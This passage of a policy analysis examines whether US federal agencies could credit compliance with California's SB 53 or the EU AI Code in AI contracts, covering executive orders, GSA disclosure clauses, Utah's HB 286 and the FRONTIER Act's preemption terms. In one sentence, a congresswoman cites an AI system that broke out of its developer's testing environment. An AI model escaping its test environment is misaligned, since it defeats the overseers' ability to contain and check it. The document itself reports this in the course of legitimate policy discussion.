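President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order required the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. States whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous" also lost access to some federal broadband money. Mitchell (2026), in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, adds that the order directed the White House science office to recommend a federal law preempting state laws that conflict with the administration's AI policy.

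The main objection in the order is that fifty different sets of state rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups. An acceptance clause would help a little by keeping a federal framework condition from adding another set. But another objection in the order is that some state laws regulate beyond the state's borders. If complying with SB 53 helped a company win federal contracts, a federal agency would be helping California's law gain influence outside the state.

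No federal lawsuit against SB 53 is known, eleven months after it took effect, though the law seems an obvious candidate for one. The order told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment, and SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. The Justice Department did sue over Colorado's AI Act, which dealt with discrimination by automated systems. Colorado replaced that act in May 2026 before any court ruled, so the government's arguments remain untested.

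The Justice Department has a reason to oppose accepting SB 53 compliance, because it might challenge the law in court. If its lawyers argued that SB 53 was unconstitutional, California could reply that GSA relied on the same law to choose vendors. That reply would embarrass the government, though it would not settle a First Amendment claim.

In a legislative framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House sought a "minimally burdensome national standard". A federal law modelled on SB 53 might arguably qualify, since SB 53 has few fixed requirements and covers few companies. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) unanimously invited comments on a draft policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no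 authority to preempt state law.

The FTC's theory fits SB 53 poorly. The president asked the FTC about state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs, while SB 53 requires developers to publish documents and report incidents. None of these federal actions is a statute, and GSA may still lawfully refer to SB 53, though its officials would have to explain to the White House why they wanted to.

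### The White House letter on Utah's bill

The best evidence of how the administration views a law like SB 53 comes from Utah's HB 286, a bill proposed by Republican State Representative Doug Fiefia. It covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. These larger developers would have had to publish a safety plan, and a state office would have received reports of safety incidents within 15 days. SB 53 uses the same thresholds and deadline.

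On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Utah AI bill, and considered it "an unfixable bill". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports this, taking the quotation from the news site The Next Web. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

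Unlike SB 53, HB 286 also required child protection plans for large chatbots that minors could foreseeably use. The quoted passage gives no reasons, so the White House may have objected mainly to that requirement. But the word "unfixable" suggests that deleting it would not have resolved the objection. Since the administration so firmly opposed a Republican state's version of SB 53, it would probably not approve a federal clause that rewards compliance with California's law.

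The White House may soon have to repeat or revise its position, because Fiefia, now a state senator-elect, plans to reintroduce the legislation in the coming session (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### Objections to European rules

The administration's public complaints about Europe have mostly concerned digital taxes and rules for online platforms. In a memorandum of 21 February 2025, President Trump told trade officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and other burdens on American technology companies. In August 2025 he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that kept such taxes or platform rules. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative listed European companies that might face fees or restrictions in the United States, including Mistral, which has signed the EU Code.

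In April 2025, Bloomberg reported that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the Code itself, which experts were still drafting. The letter predates the final text, so it is weak evidence of what American officials think of the safety chapter that signatories now follow. No American trade measure aimed at the Code is known.

Most of the large American developers signed the EU Code, so a GSA official could present accepting compliance with it as credit for work that American companies have already done. Opponents could reply that the companies did the work under pressure from the EU, and that the federal government should not add to that pressure. Meta, which refused to sign, would have a reason to make that argument.

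### The disclosure of changes made for other governments

Federal contract rules already include a question about compliance with other governments' AI rules, but its purpose is not to give credit for compliance. The question originated in OMB memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum lists information that an agency may request if it needs more assurance that a model follows the two Unbiased AI Principles. One item is whether anyone has changed or configured the model to follow "any regulation from a government other than the U.S. Federal Government".

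The wording covers California's regulations as well as the EU's, because California's government is not the federal government. But the item is optional, and any such request should focus on what is directly relevant to the principles. The same list includes content filters, tests for bias, and training done abroad. The concern is presumably that another government's rules have made a model's answers politically biased. That concern has little to do with biological weapons or stolen model weights.

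GSA made the optional request a requirement and then revised that requirement twice. In the table below, the June wording is a paraphrase from Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), and the last row is based on MeriTalk's summary of the final clause.

| Text | What the vendor discloses | Duty? | Covers California? | Covers the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
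| M-26-04, December 2025 | Changes to comply with "any regulation from a government other than the U.S. Federal Government" | No, an agency may ask | Yes | Yes for the AI Act, less clearly for the voluntary Code |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Changes to comply with "any non-U.S. federal government or commercial compliance or regulatory framework" | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | Changes to comply with "non-U.S. federal government statutes, regulations, or policies" | Yes | Probably | Yes |
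| GSA clause, October 2026 | Changes made at a foreign government's request or to comply with its requirements | Yes, after due diligence | No, on an ordinary reading | Probably |

The words "non-U.S. federal government" in the two drafts are ambiguous. They could mean foreign national governments, which would leave out California, or every government except the U.S. federal one, which would include it. The second reading matches M-26-04 and is probably what GSA meant.

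The March draft was the broadest of the four because it also covered commercial compliance frameworks, which could include private security standards. GSA gave contractors 30 days after award to make the disclosure and required 30 days' written notice before any planned material change to what they had disclosed. A developer that wanted to add a safeguard quickly to satisfy the AI Office might therefore have had to wait or leave its federal contractor in breach.

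In July, the software trade group BSA asked GSA to delete the disclosure requirement (*Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment*, 2026). Failing that, BSA wanted it limited to systems that a vendor had specifically changed at a non-US government's request, and only where the change departed materially from the standard commercial version. BSA's members include IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which have signed the Code.

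GSA adopted only part of BSA's version. It narrowed the clause to foreign governments and let contractors answer after due diligence, but it still required them to disclose changes made to comply with foreign requirements. If a developer adds a safeguard for all its customers worldwide because of the AI Act, a federal contractor probably has to disclose it under the final clause, though it would not have had to under BSA's version.

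A vendor therefore no longer has to tell GSA about changes made for California. Agencies can still ask about them under M-26-04, which expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it. An acceptance clause that named SB 53 would fit the current GSA clause better than it would have fitted either draft.

### Why a disclosed change is hard to credit

To meet the Code's requirement to reduce biological risk, a developer might train its model to refuse detailed questions about making a virus more contagious. Under an acceptance clause, the refusal would help meet the contract's conditions, but it would also be recorded in the contract file as a change made for a foreign government. The contracting officer would have to decide whether it counted for the vendor, against it, or both.

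The two provisions do not strictly contradict each other, because requiring a vendor to disclose a modification does not prohibit it. An officer could ask why the vendor modified its model and decide that the change was an improvement, but an officer without technical training would have little basis for deciding that. The rest of the clause would also encourage suspicion. According to MeriTalk, it requires contractors to maximize the use of systems that are developed and operated in the United States and protected against foreign government control. A cautious vendor might give up the credit to avoid describing its model as shaped by the EU.

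Leaving out the disclosure would be risky too. Vought tells agencies to identify the relevant M-26-04 requirements as material to eligibility and payment. If a vendor claimed credit for a safeguard under the Code but did not mention it when an agency asked about changes made for other governments, the vendor would have given the agency two inconsistent accounts of the same model.

The disclosure problem is worse for the Code than for SB 53. Publishing a framework or filing an incident report does not modify or configure a model, so a developer could do most of what SB 53 requires and have nothing to disclose. The Code requires safeguards that reduce risk to a level the company finds acceptable, and those safeguards often change the model. The Code therefore leaves developers with more to disclose, although it also gives a federal buyer more assurance than SB 53 does.

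Another provision in the March draft could have put a company's safety framework in conflict with its contract. It barred an AI system from refusing to produce outputs on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies", and it gave the government a licence for any lawful purpose. A company's policy of refusing certain biology questions is arguably discretionary, since SB 53 lets the company choose its safeguards. GSA's drafters may have been thinking of political refusals, but the text made no exception for safety.

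### Signs that the administration might be more receptive

The administration has shown some interest in checking frontier models when the federal government or the companies are in charge. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to establish voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. On 29 September, he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. It is voluntary and has no legal force.

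The review order and the accord suggest that the administration does not object to risk assessment or outside auditing themselves. It seems to object to who requires them. If so, the administration would be more likely to agree to the nine-part specimen condition than to an acceptance clause naming SB 53, even though the condition requires more of vendors.

The accord could also serve as an alternative benchmark. A GSA official looking for an existing set of promises would find it much easier to defend one that the president had signed. The accord also includes an external auditor, so it may cover something that SB 53 leaves out. But a company can ignore the accord without breaking any law. A contract could fix this by requiring the vendor to do what the developer promised in the accord, with termination as the penalty. The agency would still need to know what the auditor examined, because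 an audit of financial controls, for example, would reveal little about dangerous capabilities.

Supporters can also argue that acceptance adds no new federal rule, because agencies would accept documents that companies already write. GSA has said that it wants to reduce duplicative compliance burdens. This argument works once a federal framework condition exists. Until then, an official who opposes regulation can reply that not creating the condition is the easiest way to avoid duplicate work.

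GSA has shown that it will back down when companies complain. Will reports that it dropped most of the language about unbiased AI principles after receiving more than 75 comments over the summer. Mondaq (2026) describes the replacement as a single duty to use reasonable efforts toward accuracy and objectivity. If developers and integrators asked for acceptance, GSA might well agree, at least for federal documents. But the industry has mostly lobbied for preemption, which would remove the state laws altogether.

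### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws without replacing them. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed combining preemption with federal rules in a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The draft covered transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent verification, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years.

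The preemption clause drew immediate opposition. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, president of ARI, argued that the clause turned a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it, warning that technology companies would use the clause in court to get state measures struck down.

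Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) gives the sponsors' reasons. Obernolte wanted "clear rules of the road" for developers, and Trahan wanted a single national standard for the largest ones. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment.

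The bill uses the same 10^26 threshold as SB 53 but sorts companies differently. A large developer needs only $50 million in revenue but must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. The very large tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A start-up that had spent billions on AI but earned just over $50 million would be a large developer under the bill but not under SB 53. A company with $600 million in revenue and modest AI spending would be a large developer only under SB 53.

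Under the bill, large developers would have to write, publish and follow a framework, as they do in California. The main addition is a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for the framework's contents, with a 180-day deadline for the rulemaking. Large developers would also need an independent compliance audit every year, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Penalties could reach $1 million per day, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

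Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation with access to unredacted materials at any time. It would judge whether their safeguards reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Verifiers would therefore assess more than whether a company followed its own document. But weighing benefits against a catastrophe is difficult, and two competent verifiers might easily disagree about the same model.

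The bill would help a federal buyer substantially, but the buyer would still need its own contract terms. Minimum requirements under the bill could cover the first five parts of the specimen condition, and the audits would help with the sixth. Incident reports would go to the Under Secretary, not to the agency using the model, and the public would see only a redacted audit report. But an agency would probably find it easier to arrange access to this information with another federal office than with Cal OES or the AI Office.

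Section 8 needs clarification before an agency relies on it. It lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and it is the "exclusive means" by which any federal actor may restrict a frontier model on those grounds. The GSA clause lets the government suspend its own use of a model at any time. The two provisions should be compatible, because a customer that stops using a product does not normally restrict it for anyone else. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that preserves agencies' contract rights.

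### What preemption would do to SB 53

The July summary has no provision for accepting compliance with state or foreign rules. Its closest provision requires frameworks to incorporate widely accepted national, international and industry approaches. A developer could draw on the Code's methods in its federal framework, but signing the Code would not count as compliance.

Section 9(b) of the July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. According to the summary, the clause is aimed at SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Because the word "new" could be read to exempt laws already in force, courts would have to decide how much weight to give the sponsors' stated aim.

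If the clause did displace SB 53, an agency would have little reason to keep using SB 53's text as a contract standard once the federal framework existed. It could instead accept compliance with the FRONTIER Act, which would avoid both the political objection to California and the delegation problem of relying on another government.

The states' own acceptance provisions could then become useful, particularly the one in Illinois. A federal text can replace the whole Illinois act only if it includes certain audits, and the bill includes them. The provisions would matter only if enough of the states' laws survived preemption.

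The bill's exception for state procurement would leave California free to require frameworks from its own suppliers. Executive Order 14365 likewise directed officials not to propose preempting state laws on state procurement. Both distinguish government purchasing from regulation, which supports a federal framework condition in principle. However, the exception protects states as buyers, not a federal agency that wants to rely on a state's rules for developers.

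On 19 November, Trahan released a revised summary that replaced the ceiling with "floor preemption", which preempts weaker state laws but lets stricter ones survive. She has not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast. The change might not save the parts of SB 53 that a federal buyer would use, because SB 53 has no audit requirement and no minimum standards for frameworks. If the revised bill keeps both, it would probably preempt California's framework rules as weaker, while the Illinois audit requirement might survive.

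Much would depend on whether courts compared whole laws or individual duties. If they compared individual duties, California's quarterly summaries of internal use might survive even if its framework requirement did not. An acceptance clause would then have to list the duties still in force, because contracting officers could not be expected to work that out themselves. SB 53's whistleblower protections should be safer under either version because they fall outside the three areas the July bill would preempt.

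### What changes in January

Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress meets in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. If the current Congress ends without passing the FRONTIER Act, the bill will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. LegiScan records no action on the bill since the House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced.

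Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte, a Republican, has not signed on to Trahan's changes and that she may go ahead without him. Her revised bill would include floor preemption, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Those disclosure and audit duties would go beyond SB 53's summaries of internal use and would better fit the internal-use part of the specimen condition.

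Democrats could pass a bill protecting SB 53 in the House with their majority, but most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so they would need four Republican votes there. They would also need either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which is 31 and 11 more than the Democrats have.

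AI safety legislation has some support in both parties. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House has two Democratic co-chairs, one Republican co-chair and more than two dozen members. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, outlined a separate plan in November. Neither group is known to have proposed accepting SB 53 or EU Code compliance in federal contracts.

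The disagreement over preemption is narrower than it appears in public, at least for catastrophic risk. On the panel that Keith covered on 1 December, Fiefia opposed broad preemption but thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that industry wanted a harmonized national approach. Alan Butler of EPIC wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave direct conflicts to the ordinary rules of preemption. Fiefia also criticized a three-year preemption period in the FRONTIER Act, which was in the June draft but does not appear in the July summary.

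States may add to the pressure for a deal. The elections gave Democrats full control of six more state governments, and Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. More state laws on frontier AI would make a common federal benchmark more valuable to developers, but they would also make it harder to justify accepting California's law alone.

Congress could also put a framework condition for defence purchases in the annual defence authorization act, which it nearly always passes and often uses to set contract rules. It could do this without settling preemption. The same section could include an acceptance provision, though its sponsors would need support from members who dislike California's law.

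### Executive action, statute or reuse

An agency that wanted the benefits of acceptance could ask the executive branch to name SB 53 and the Code, wait for Congress to act, or reuse companies' documents without naming either regime.

| Route | Who must agree | What could stop it | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive action naming SB 53 or the Code | GSA or OMB, and in practice the White House | The administration's policy on state and EU rules | Until an official rescinds it |
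| Statute | Both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber | A filibuster, a veto or the preemption dispute | Until Congress changes it |
| Reuse of evidence without naming either | The buying agency, or GSA for a wider clause | Opposition to any framework condition, or too few expert staff | For the contract, or until GSA changes the clause |

Executive action would be the fastest way to create a government-wide rule, but it is the least likely under this administration. It would require officials to endorse a California law while a Justice Department task force exists to challenge state AI laws. If a later administration adopted the clause, its successor could remove it just as quickly.

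A statute would last longer and could settle the questions of authority, preemption and access to evidence together. But the leading bill would create a new federal framework rather than adopt California's or the EU's. If it passed, agencies could accept compliance with that law and would have little reason to name SB 53 or the Code.

Reuse is the most realistic route for now, and agencies already do a little of it. M-26-04 requires them to ask vendors for model, system or data cards, which often summarize the risks a developer has identified and how it has reduced them. SB 53 lets a developer put its transparency report in a system card. An agency that buys a frontier model may therefore already have a document that the developer wrote partly to comply with California law.

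Vought also leaves room to use this information for more than checking bias. A footnote in his memorandum allows agencies to use the disclosures more broadly when they evaluate offers, if the solicitation includes relevant evaluation factors. An agency could make the quality of a developer's safety framework one of those factors. The extra requests under M-26-04 should stick to the unbiased-AI principles, so the agency would have to ask for the framework under its own authority. It could use wording like this invented example:

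> The vendor shall provide the developer's current written account of how the developer assesses and limits severe risks from the supplied model. The vendor may submit an existing document, whatever its original purpose.

A framework written for SB 53 would qualify, as would one sent to the EU's AI Office or an account prepared for the White House accord. A small developer could write its own short document. The agency would judge each document without having to judge California's or the EU's rules, so the clause would still work if SB 53 were preempted or the US had a dispute with the EU.

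This wording would also ease the problem with the foreign-modification disclosure. A vendor would still have to disclose that its model refuses certain biology questions because of European rules, but the agency would credit the refusal rather than compliance with those rules. The contracting officer could test whether the refusal worked and whether it also blocked legitimate questions from agency staff.

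An evaluation factor only affects who wins the contract. To hold the vendor to the framework afterwards, the agency would have to attach a dated copy to the contract and add its own terms on notice and access. A vendor that resells another company's model might not be able to agree to those terms, since Vought acknowledges that resellers depend on the developer's willingness to cooperate. White House officials who oppose safety requirements of any kind could also tell agencies to stop asking for frameworks, but they would have to argue against reading documents that the largest developers already publish.
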